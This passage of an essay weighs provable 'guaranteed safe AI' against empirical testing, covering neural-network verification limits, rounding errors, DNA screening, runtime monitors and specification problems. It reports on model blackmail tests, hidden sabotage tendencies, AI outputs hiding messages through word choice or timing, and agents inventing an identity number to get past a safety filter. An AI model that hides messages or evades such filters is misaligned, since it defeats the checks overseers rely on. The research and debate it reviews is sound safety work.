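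Defenders can also claim less for GS AI by presenting it as one layer of protection among several. One of them described it as "largely a swiss cheesey worldview", in which imperfect layers cover one another's holes. Hatfield-Dodds would probably mostly agree with that. But such a guarantee is much harder to discredit than one that was supposed to be enough by itself, because any single failure can be blamed on the other layers. Defenders who take this line need to say how much risk their layer removes, or they can again be accused of vagueness.

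### What would make a lab give up on experiment?

The same question applies to the labs. Their individual experiments often fail, and they publish some of the failures, including Anthropic's first remedy for blackmail by its models and DeepMind's attempt to reverse-engineer networks completely. Anthropic has also set dated targets for itself. At the level of individual experiments and targets, the empiricist approach is much easier to test than GS AI.

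When a test turns out to be unreliable, perhaps because the model has recognised it, researchers build a better one. That is usually the right response, but it means that no failure ever counts against testing as a whole. The critic on LessWrong made a related complaint, that Anthropic could justify scaling under any circumstances.

DeepMind has come closest to naming a result that would count against its approach, by stating its assumption of approximate continuity. If a new model far outperformed its predecessor across many tasks, the argument for learning from weaker systems would be weaker. Such a leap in abilities would be fairly easy to see, though a sudden change in behaviour might not be.

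A lab could set itself a test like the lock bet, using deliberately misaligned models of the kind Anthropic already plans to try its assessments on. One team could prepare twenty models, ten with a hidden tendency to sabotage, and a separate team of auditors could have a month to identify them. The lab could announce beforehand how many the auditors would have to catch before it relied on the same methods to release a product. If the auditors did no better than guessing, the lab would have to justify the release on other grounds or hold the model back.

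Even bad auditing results would not push the lab towards proofs. They are a reason to audit better or to stop building stronger models, but they don't make a world model easier to write. Both approaches can fail. If Safeguarded AI has little to show at the end of 2027, the British government will have lost some research money. The labs, however, are releasing models while they find out whether their approach works, so they have the stronger reason to say in advance which result would make them stop.

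## Can safety be proved about a large neural network?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers think developers can currently verify only small neural networks. The models that worry people are enormous, so this objection would apply even if a programme for guaranteed safe AI had money, deadlines and clear tests.

Proofs about a large neural network are possible in principle, because a trained network is a fixed calculation. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (weights), adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing negative sums with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that this is a precise sequence of instructions, like a program, so formal methods can apply to it. Scale makes this difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier with access only to a model's outputs must, in the worst case,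 try every input. A practical verifier therefore has to look inside the network and analyze many inputs at once.

### How an error bound grows

The simplest way to prove that a network's output is safe for a whole range of inputs is interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with a range for each input and, at each step of the computation, calculates a range that is certain to contain the result. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and that one calculation covers every value of x. If the range for the final output contains nothing unsafe, the proof is complete.

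These ranges are always correct, but they can be far too wide. Take x − x, where x is again between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers, so it includes 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and returns [−1, 1]. Cutting the starting range into ten equal pieces narrows the answer to [−0.1, 0.1]. But a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving each number's range creates about 10<sup>925</sup> pieces.

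The excess width builds up over many layers. Suppose each layer has 100 units, each unit sums 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, and each input to the first layer may be wrong by up to 10<sup>−6</sup>. If all the errors push a sum in the same direction, it is wrong by 100 × 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>−5</sup>. The bound grows tenfold with every layer and reaches 1 after six layers, which makes it useless if the numbers in the network are around 1.

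Independent random errors mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so a sum of 100 errors is about ten times as large as one error. The weights of 0.1 bring it back to 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the error stays about the same size through all six layers. If each error is equally likely to push up or down, the chance that all 100 push a given unit upward is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

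The actual worst case depends on the weights. If they are all positive, upward errors do grow to 1. If their signs are mixed at random, errors that all add together in one unit will partly cancel in the others, and the largest possible error after six layers is typically below 0.001. Interval arithmetic gives 1 in both cases because it does not track how errors in different units are related.

### The argument over rounding

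Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against a formal library of machine-learning methods, partly because large models do not give exactly repeatable results. The variation comes from rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips that run large models add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so the same prompt can produce slightly different results.

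In the comments on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro answered that a verifier only needs an interval wide enough to contain every result that rounding could produce, not the exact result. Another commenter objected that for a system like Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, running in 8-bit arithmetic, the intervals would "blow up massively" and the bounds would be vacuous. The commenter inferred this from tiny models on toy tasks, where the problem came from imperfect weights rather than rounding.

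Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can become far too wide, giving x − x as an example. But he pointed out that better methods track correlations between quantities, and he expected advanced AI theorem provers to find the true bound.

The commenter replied that tracking all possible correlations takes exponential time. For instance, 40 units with two possible states each have about a trillion combinations. The commenter also doubted that the true bound would be reassuring, because someone who controlled the order of the additions might be able to steer a model to a dangerous extent. If so, no prover could show that the steering stays within safe limits.

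The six-layer example supports each of them in part. When the weights have mixed signs, tracking rounding errors more carefully shrinks the bound a thousandfold, as Omohundro would expect. This can't help when all the weights are positive, because the worst case can actually occur. The commenter thought it was reasonable to assume that no adversary controls the rounding. A guarantee could include that assumption explicitly, but it would then no longer cover the worst case.

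### What network verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). For each task, a tool is given a network and a property, and must prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. In 2025 the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples in the main track, with no recorded wrong answers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

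α,β-CROWN improves on plain intervals by bounding each quantity with straight-line functions of the inputs, so that x − x comes out as 0. Where a unit might either pass on its sum or replace it with zero, the tool can split the problem into two cases and bound them separately. The number of cases can double with each split, so it matters which unit the tool splits first. Davis (2026) and five co-authors found that looking ahead before choosing gave consistent speedups in α,β-CROWN and another leading tool.

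The networks in the competition varied widely.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller, with a test of its stability | 275 | 6 | The drone settles down from any state in a given region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The turning advice obeys set rules over a range of situations |
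| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in the picture is about as far away as requested |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Small changes to chosen pixels don't change the label |

These are the sizes of the networks that people entered, which doesn't mean anyone proved anything about the largest. The winner's totals come from the main track, which excluded VGG-16, the vision transformers and the drone controller. A network with more parameters is also not always harder to verify. The big image generator has only five inputs that vary, and a verifier can split five ranges far more easily than 3,072.

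Even so, the tools prove theorems, each covering more inputs than anyone could test. For small networks, the method is becoming a routine part of engineering. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* takes users of MATLAB, a common engineering program, through a proof about the aircraft networks. The competition also allowed only about two minutes per property for those networks, so a tool that ran out of time might have succeeded with more.

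The large language models behind chatbots are transformers. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Llama 3 405B has more than five million times as many parameters as these networks.

The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot's work. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. But a separate, larger language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. If an unusual phrasing produces numbers outside the range covered, the proof doesn't apply.

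The rounding problem also affected verdicts in the competition, even though its networks were far smaller than a chatbot's. Some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored every tool twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Twelve proofs reported by the runner-up, NeuralSAT, counted as correct under the strict rule but wrong under the looser one.

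Developers could instead train networks to be easier to verify, for example by limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this reduces accuracy too much for the weak guarantees it gives, because the limit also restricts attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out the relevant parts of its input.

### Shorter proofs, or weaker ones

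A verifier might need far less computing time if researchers first worked out how the network reaches its answers. Gross and colleagues pursue this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Suppose a network picks the largest of ten numbers, each from 0 to 99. Trying every input would take 10<sup>20</sup> runs. If researchers discovered that the network compares numbers in pairs and passes on the larger one, they could instead check the 4,950 possible pairs of different numbers and prove separately that the network combines the comparisons correctly.

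But a trained network carries out such a method only approximately. The proof has to bound the worst case of every small deviation, and those bounds can add up across layers, as the rounding errors did. The toy models in the 2024 exchange had this problem.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed replacing proof with "heuristic arguments", which rest on explicit assumptions of independence. In the six-layer example, such an argument would assume that the errors are unrelated and estimate the final error at about 10<sup>−6</sup>. This is far more useful than a bound of 1, and anyone who finds a connection between the errors can challenge the estimate.

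The estimate can also be badly wrong if the assumption fails. If all the weights are positive and every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the typical error more than triples in a single layer. This may not matter much for rounding. But researchers who worry that a model might have learned to deceive them are worried about structure inside the network, so they can't safely assume there is none.

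### Checking what the network produces

Omohundro's main answer was that the large network itself doesn't need a proof. He conceded that trying to bound the behaviour of complex networks such as transformers might not be fruitful. He proposed requiring the AI to write a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements. If the AI can't do this, he wrote, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect their verifier to provide a proof certificate that people can audit.

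For the gate controller, engineers would write down the requirement that both motors never run together. A language model would then write the controller and a list meant to include every state the controller can reach. A small checking program would confirm that the starting state is on the list, that every step from a listed state leads to a listed state, and that no listed state has both motors running. It would go through the same twelve steps as before. If the list omits a reachable state, one of those steps leads off the list and the checker rejects the proof.

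As with ARIA's tools, nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. The AI's size and rounding errors affect only whether it finds a valid proof. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a very long proof. A program can check the proof, so people need only make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

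Network verifiers could also help where a task calls for a learned controller. The large model could supply a small one, and tools like α,β-CROWN could try to prove it safe. The competition's drone controller is a small learned controller, but its designers used another small network to approximate how the drone moves, so a proof is only as good as that approximation. Network verifiers also usually give an answer without a proof that others can check. Kaulen and colleagues hope to require one eventually.

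The proof checker still has to run on real hardware. Omohundro gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack that reads memory in a pattern that flips neighbouring bits. A checker running on vulnerable memory could accept a false proof even if its code were perfect. He proposed extending the formal model to include the physics of the memory chip. This again requires modelling a physical device, which is difficult, though the chip is a much smaller object than a language model.

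### Would anyone wait for the proof?

The commenter who raised the rounding problem thought this plan was "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. A footnote limited the claim to a world where the rule applied to all potentially dangerous uses of AI.

With that limit, the charge is persuasive. People ask language models to draft contracts, discuss symptoms, negotiate and give advice, and any of these can do harm. Most of the results are not programs, and nobody has a formal statement of what makes medical advice safe. A company that required a proof before letting its model act would have to give up most of this work to rivals that didn't require one.

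Requiring a proof for each action would also cause delays. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each proof takes a minute to find. One machine would need almost a week to find the proofs for one day's actions. Proving a general policy once and letting the agent act within it would avoid this delay, but only in jobs regular enough for such a policy to exist.

Omohundro expected powerful AI to find and exploit flaws in unverified systems. If it does, verifying a bank's login system could cost less than leaving it unverified. A company would have much less reason to demand a proof before its model drafts a letter.

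The charge is also weaker against a government rule that required proofs only for machines such as DNA synthesisers and power-grid controllers, where a mistake could be catastrophic and the output is definite enough to check. If the rule bound every company, none would lose business to a less careful domestic rival, though competitors abroad might still gain. The advocates would then have a guarantee for a few dangerous machines, but would need other protection against everything else an AI might do.

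### The falling price of a proof

Engineers had verified substantial programs before AI could help, including a C compiler (CompCert) and the core of an operating system (seL4). But each took experts a great deal of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) gives this as the reason verified software remains rare in production.

Yao tested AI on a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The proof must pass the checker of Lean, a programming language designed for proofs as well as programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks with up to 50 model calls per task.

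Closed models from US companies, run without extended reasoning, did about as well on the original test procedure as earlier ones had. Results improved greatly when Yao let models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematical library, and they improved further with more attempts. The gate example suggests why repeated attempts are useful. A failed proof does no harm, and the checker keeps it from being counted as a success.

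This is strong evidence that AI can write proofs for programs of the kind in the benchmark. It is weaker evidence about large commercial systems, and Yao calls for harder tests drawn from modern code. The benchmark also supplies the specification, which somebody has to write in a real project. Yao's supervisor was Max Tegmark, a leading advocate of provable safety, but anyone with the proofs can rerun the checker, so the result does not depend on trusting either of them.

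Jason Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a much larger project. Hickey, a formal-methods specialist, spent five weeks directing a fleet of AI agents using consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a verified compiler of about 5,000 lines of Lean, and another 11,000 lines for a program that manages several tasks at once and the applications that run on it. No human reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey also submitted a chip design for manufacture.

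The chip was only partly verified. In the version he first submitted in August 2026, 288 of its 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs that the Lean checker had approved. AI agents wrote the rest in the ordinary way. Some later steps relied on other checking tools because no general software exists for bringing standard chip designs into Lean.

Hickey also reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, though the error log for the mathematical part of the project reached entry number 256. The errors included claims that went beyond the measurements and pitfalls in the wording of formal statements. One of his rules forbids agents from weakening a statement to make it easier to prove. A proof checker can't enforce that rule, because a proof of the weaker statement is still valid.

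Hickey argues that when AI writes code faster than people can read it, a proof checker saves time because people can safely use code that nobody has reviewed. This contradicts the charge that proofs are uncompetitive. His own experience supports the argument, but he is a specialist reporting on his own work. A trial comparing ordinary programming teams that use proofs with ones that use tests would be much better evidence.

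### What the progress leaves untouched

The case against proof looks weakest when it rests on the labour of writing proofs, as OpenAI's does. AI has already cut that labour considerably for programs with a clear specification. Labs now have less reason to cite it for not verifying such software, although they still have to write specifications and fit verified code into existing systems.

DeepMind's point about size has held up much better. AI that finds proofs more quickly may help verify larger networks, but it can't prove a false statement, and a large network may actually fail in some of the worst cases. The competition's results give no reason to expect a proof soon that a frontier model will behave well on every prompt. This limits what advocates of guaranteed safe AI can prove about AI, but it doesn't defeat their whole approach, because they can check a model's output instead.

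Advocates of provable safety can answer the objection that large networks are too big to verify only for tasks where the AI produces a definite output and people can state formally what would make it safe. A motor controller meets both conditions. Much of what people now ask of chatbots doesn't, and faster theorem provers won't change that unless someone can specify what the proof should establish.

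## Can real-world safety be specified well enough to prove?

In guaranteed safe AI (GS AI), people must write the safety specification and the world model before anything can be proved. Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, has named the two critiques of GS AI that she found most substantial, and both concern this preparatory work much more than the proof itself.

### From a wish to a machine

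Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic researcher who bet against the unpickable lock, gave one of those critiques in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He spoke only for himself and said he quite liked formal verification. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that he thinks about a million developers use. A programmer gives it a rule, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and the tool tries random inputs, trying to find one that breaks the rule.

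In the talk he described four levels at which people can think about a system. For the gate controller, they would be:

- **Property:** something that must always or never be true, such as "both motors never run together".
- **Specification:** what the system does, including when it starts and stops each motor.
- **Implementation:** the code that actually runs.
- **Reality:** the relays, the shaft and the gate.

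(What GS AI calls a safety specification is closer to a property in this scheme.)

Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial difficulty in the gap between each level and the next. Engineers can prove that the rules for the motors guarantee the property, and that the code follows the rules. But a proof about the code can't cover a relay that welds shut unless someone has modelled the relay. Another gap lies above the first level, between the property and what people wanted. For example, a gate can close on a child without breaking any rule about running two motors at once.

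He argues that with GS AI "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because its advocates still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather they did threat modelling directly, by listing the dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't happen.

Moving the problem from the AI system to an explicit world model can be worthwhile if it is easier to solve there. An explicit model gives critics something definite to check, and engineers can reuse it for many AI systems. A model of a motor and a shaft is much easier to check than a large neural network, but a model of a human body may well be harder.

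Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their 2024 paper, but declined to co-write it. In a comment on Ammann's reply to the critics, he said that he admired the people involved and would love to see a demonstration, but didn't believe the agenda's core claims.

### What the Mars lander's proof covered

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a similar case at greater length. One example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, programming and software faults make up about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Since about half of all Mars missions have failed, perfect software would reduce the failure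 rate only to about 40%.

Dickson expects the serious dangers from AI to be much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state. Google scientists took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at that resolution would fill about 1.4 million petabytes.

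These figures show that nobody will be able to simulate a person exactly any time soon. That counts against GS AI only if its guarantees require an exact simulation, and its defenders deny that they do.

Dickson also argues that proofs about drones or DNA machines would be so valuable that, if they were at all practical, some would already exist. That argument is somewhat weaker now, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce since he wrote. It still has some force against world models, because no one has measured them getting easier to build.

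### Two meanings of safe DNA

Both critics used DNA synthesis as an example. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to propose that a synthesiser must prove each sequence safe for humans. He thought this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Nobody can formalise "harmless to humans" today. A genetic sequence might encode a virus or a poison, or someone might insert it into a patient's own cells. Whether it does harm can also depend on the dose, the person and what the buyer intends.

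A narrower requirement is easy to write down. Let H be a list of 30-letter stretches of DNA taken from known pathogens. An order passes if none of its 30-letter stretches is in H. A 3,000-letter order contains 2,971 such stretches, and a computer can check them all quickly. Engineers could prove that a synthesiser's controller never starts an order that fails this check.

But such a list falls far short of specifying "harmless". It won't include new pathogens or most variants of known ones. DNA can usually encode each building block of a protein in several ways. If each of 100 building blocks could be encoded in only two ways, about 10<sup>30</sup> different sequences would make the same protein.

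David Manheim, commenting on Dickson's post, complained that it attacked the broad requirement when the proposal was to check narrower questions. He quoted a published example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". He also thought Dickson had conflated Dalrymple and colleagues' approach with Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims.

Omohundro has since said that he and Tegmark assumed a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser would make nothing else. By his account, they never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe, so Hatfield-Dodds misread their paper. But Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to keep the risk of "harmful applications" below a set bound, which is the broad requirement, so Dickson was criticising a real proposal.

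Omohundro's approved list is far safer than a list of known pathogens because it automatically excludes new pathogens. But it also excludes every new enzyme until the board has considered it, and the board would have to rely on ordinary biology, including experiments, to make its decision. The proof would guarantee only that the machine follows the board's decisions.

### A screening system under formal analysis

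SecureDNA, a system available to DNA laboratories since 2022, meets something like the narrow requirement. It compares orders with a secret list of hazards while keeping the orders private. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) presents the first formal analysis of how its computers communicate.

Cryptographers had already proved the abstract mathematics behind SecureDNA sound, but the system's written descriptions never stated its security goals precisely. The researchers therefore had to reconstruct the procedure partly from the source code and write down the goals themselves. They found that the procedure never identified the laboratory to the servers holding the list. An attacker who tricked an honest laboratory into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that laboratory and get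 around the query limit, which is meant to keep people from working out what is on the list. SecureDNA's developers adopted the proposed fix in a later version.

This is a good result for formal methods, and it came from carefully specifying a small piece of the problem that required no biology. Sherman and colleagues did not examine whether the list contains the right sequences, and they note that dangerous mutants are too numerous to list. The system's developers include a sample of them and change the sample from time to time.

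Even a perfect proof about SecureDNA would not cover DNA made without its screening. Someone can buy a synthesiser for less than $50,000 or use a laboratory that doesn't screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that more than 30 leading providers had voluntarily committed to screening, but argued that the voluntary system penalised companies that invest in safety.

### Right without being exact

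Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every model of the world is imperfect, but argues that a model can be correct without being exact. This is the idea behind a sound over-approximation, which errs only on the side of caution.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater on a chemical vessel that must stay below 50°C. The engineers don't know how fast the vessel will warm up, but they are sure it never gains more than 2 degrees a minute. Its temperature is now between 20 and 25 degrees, so after t minutes it will be at most 25 + 2t degrees, or 45 degrees after ten minutes. Ten minutes of heating are therefore safe as long as the 2-degree limit holds, even though nobody has predicted the temperature or measured the starting point exactly. This is Ammann's answer to Dickson's point about starting conditions.

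She also rejects his claim that GS AI's advocates mostly promise failure rates of zero. In her account there are several kinds of guarantee:

- A yes-or-no proof establishes, for example, that the vessel will stay below 50 degrees for the next ten minutes.
- A proof of a bound establishes that the chance of reaching 50 degrees is at most, say, 1%.
- A proof of convergence establishes that a calculation would arrive at a valid bound if it ran for long enough. If it stops early, its estimate may be wrong, because it may have missed some way for the vessel to overheat.

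Dickson had already answered a similar point in the comments on his post. He thought a 1% bound was of little interest for a machine that might make a pathogen, since one failure could be a disaster and someone may be trying to cause it. He also suspected a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100%. His view seems right for pathogens, but a proved bound of 1% would be very useful for a vessel that might spoil a batch of chemicals.

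### Short guarantees and a way back

The guarantee for the vessel expires after twelve and a half minutes, when 25 + 2t reaches 50 and the model can no longer rule out overheating. Dickson had predicted that guarantees would hold only over short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees may be enough if the system can always fall back on something safe.

One design she describes pairs the AI with a simple backup controller. Suppose the backup turns the heater off, after which the vessel may gain up to 4 more degrees before it cools. Any temperature below 46 is then recoverable. Every minute, a program checks whether the vessel could leave the recoverable range within two minutes. At 41 degrees it can't, because it will reach 45 at most, so the AI stays in control. At 43 degrees it might reach 47, so the backup takes over, and the vessel peaks at 47 or less. This design requires no proof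 about the AI's plans beyond the next two minutes.

Ammann adds a runtime monitor, which compares measurements with the model while the system runs. If the vessel gains 3 degrees in a minute, the model is wrong and the backup takes over. This lets engineers use simplified models with more confidence. Her example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody proved how far those springs might differ from real rubber, but a monitor could detect when they differed.

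Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring would still be useful then, because the guarantee depends on an assumption about the vessel and the monitor checks that assumption, just as people fit smoke alarms in fire-resistant buildings.

Monitoring works only if the error shows up in time and a safe fallback exists. A heater meets both conditions. But once a laboratory has shipped a dangerous sequence to a customer, it can no longer refuse the order, and the first sign that the model was wrong might be an outbreak.

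### Too loose to be useful

A model can be sound but too cautious to be useful. If the engineers knew only that the vessel gained no more than 30 degrees a minute, their model would still be sound, but it would rule out even one minute of heating. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound models tight enough to be useful for the systems GS AI addresses.

A critic made the argument more concretely in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, using the example of a world model that has to determine whether an AI-written program contains a hidden security flaw. If the model can't tell flawed code from safe code, a cautious system has to reject all code. If it can, the critic argued, the model probably has to be nearly as intelligent as the AI that wrote the program.

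A defender replied that a world model has to predict only what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove things about a protocol without modelling its users. A world model might not need much detail to show that an AI never communicates outside one approved channel. The critic accepted examples like these but said that engineers can already check them with existing tools, and asked whether a world model would let anyone check something new. The defender suggested a model of the human body, which nobody has built, that could show whether a chemical was harmful to swallow.

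Ammann offers her own candidate, a guarantee that a virus will not infect a person. She argues that a program could establish this without simulating the person. It could pair each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two together could let the virus in, examining a patch of cell surface only about 100 nanometres in radius. With, say, 30 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, the program would have to model 150,000 pairs, which is a lot of chemistry but far less than simulating a whole body.

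The choice of test matters. HIV normally needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, so a program that checked whether any single pair of proteins was enough for entry might miss it. Checking only whether the proteins stick to each other would catch HIV but, as Ammann acknowledges, would also catch many useful drugs. She suggests developing an antibody against each suspicious protein and refusing to make those for which no antibody works, which she says is beyond current capabilities. Her proposal would also miss sequences that do harm without being part of a human virus, such as a gene for a poison.

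### Human minds

Human psychology is even harder to specify. GS AI is partly meant for AI systems so persuasive that people can't safely talk to them, and a commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann's proposal avoids the need for one by limiting how much the AI can express. If a problem has exactly one correct answer and the AI must prove its answer is correct, it can only give that answer or decline. This choice carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to hide a message in.

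Most useful writing has no single right answer. If a letter has 100 places where two wordings are equally good, its author can encode 100 bits by choosing between them. Another commenter found further gaps in the idea, since nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive, and an AI could also send signals through the timing of its replies.

Ammann considers GS AI unpromising for chatbots and a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in those areas. Ammann thinks securing software and infrastructure would make a serious difference. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one.

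### Turning words into formulas

Even when a requirement can be stated formally, somebody has to translate it from ordinary language. Suppose a bank tells its AI agent to check a customer's identity before opening an account. A correct formula requires the account to stay closed until the check has happened. An incorrect one requires only that the check happen at some point, so an agent that opened the account first and checked afterwards would pass. A verifier will accept either formula because both are grammatical.

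In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI agents and concluded that this translation is the bottleneck. In one test, GPT-4o translated written descriptions into a formal language for planning problems. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained specifically for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

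GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. A newer study in the review used GPT-5 to judge whether plans obeyed formal rules. GPT-5 scored 96.3% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, but nobody had checked whether the formal models it built had the intended meaning. For open-ended tasks, the review found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10%.

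A good specification for each action may also fail to make a whole task safe. In one study of customer-service agents, a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, the agents found another, for example by inventing a customer's identity number to get past a check. Another system did better by steering the agent to a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. With it, GPT-5 obeyed every rule in the test, and its rate of useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

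All this evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade for certainty, since most rested on one or two studies. When they repeated their search as a check, they found ten eligible studies they had missed. The review supports the claim that translation is a serious problem, but it can't show how fast the problem is shrinking.

### If proofs were free

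In a 2025 essay, Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, distinguished two kinds of failure. A program may not meet its specification, or the specification itself may be wrong. A proof rules out only the first. He doesn't try to specify human values, because he expects a powerful AI to exploit holes in any such specification, and he has similar doubts about mechanical engineering. He is more hopeful about programs that only turn an input into an output. By his account, Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than settle for several imperfect layers of protection.

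His distinction suggests a way to sort the objections to GS AI. Imagine a machine that instantly finds a proof of any statement that has one.

| Objection | Would free proofs remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs take too much expert labour | Yes | The machine does the work |
| Large networks are too big to verify | Partly | If a network can misbehave, no proof will show that it can't |
| Cautious models are too loose | Partly | Engineers could afford more detailed models, but only of things they understand |
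| Guarantees cover only short periods | Partly | Calculating further ahead is free, but uncertainty still grows |
| The world model may omit something | No | The proof takes the model as given |
| The specification may not mean what people want | No | A proof of the wrong statement is still valid |
| The real machine may differ from the one in the proof | No | Somebody has to inspect the machine |

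Dickson raises the last objection, that a customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches it. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

OpenAI's published reason for not using formal verification is that people can't carry it out at scale, which no longer applies in this test. The main objections of Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson still do. Dickson expected this in 2024, when he wrote that AI would probably help with proving, but that many of the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. He thought major help with those would come only with superhuman AI, by which time it would be too late.

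Proofs that took no effort would still help indirectly. Engineers could use the machine to check whether the gate's rules allow it to close on a child, and add a rule if they do. They could run thousands of such checks on a specification before relying on it. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will do something similar by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising consequences of it. But she doesn't want AI to write world models without people, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then build its errors into the guarantee. People would have to read and understand the models, and proofs don't make that any faster. They would also have to think of cases like the child at the gate, or have an assistant that suggested them.

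### Does a test need less?

Experimenters have to define harm too. For Anthropic's blackmail tests, someone had to decide what counted as blackmail, such as whether a veiled hint did. Hypothesis, the tool that Hatfield-Dodds maintains, doesn't need a full specification, but programmers still have to give it properties to check. Threat modelling starts with a list of harms, which may be incomplete.

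Testers have an easier task in some ways, because people can judge a model's answer after reading it, while a formal specification has to settle every case in advance. A tester can also run an agent on a real computer without describing the computer mathematically. For many ordinary faults, this makes testing far more practical than proof.

Testers can still measure the wrong thing. One large benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues covers 2,000 cases in eight categories of risk, but it can't detect risks outside those categories. The reviewers judged each study on several points, including whether the safety properties it tested matched the real risks of AI agents. They rated only six of the 38 studies, including large benchmarks, at low risk of bias overall. Ammann similarly argues that people can read the written principles of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, but that it is not clear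 what those principles will lead the model to do.

Testers lose their main advantage when studying catastrophes, because they can't let a real one happen. They build a stand-in, such as a fictional company with a fictional engineer to blackmail, and assume that the AI would behave similarly if the stakes were real. That assumption is also a world model, though nobody has written it out as one. GS AI requires a formal world model, so a critic can point to the line that is wrong.

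## What do frontier labs offer instead of proofs?

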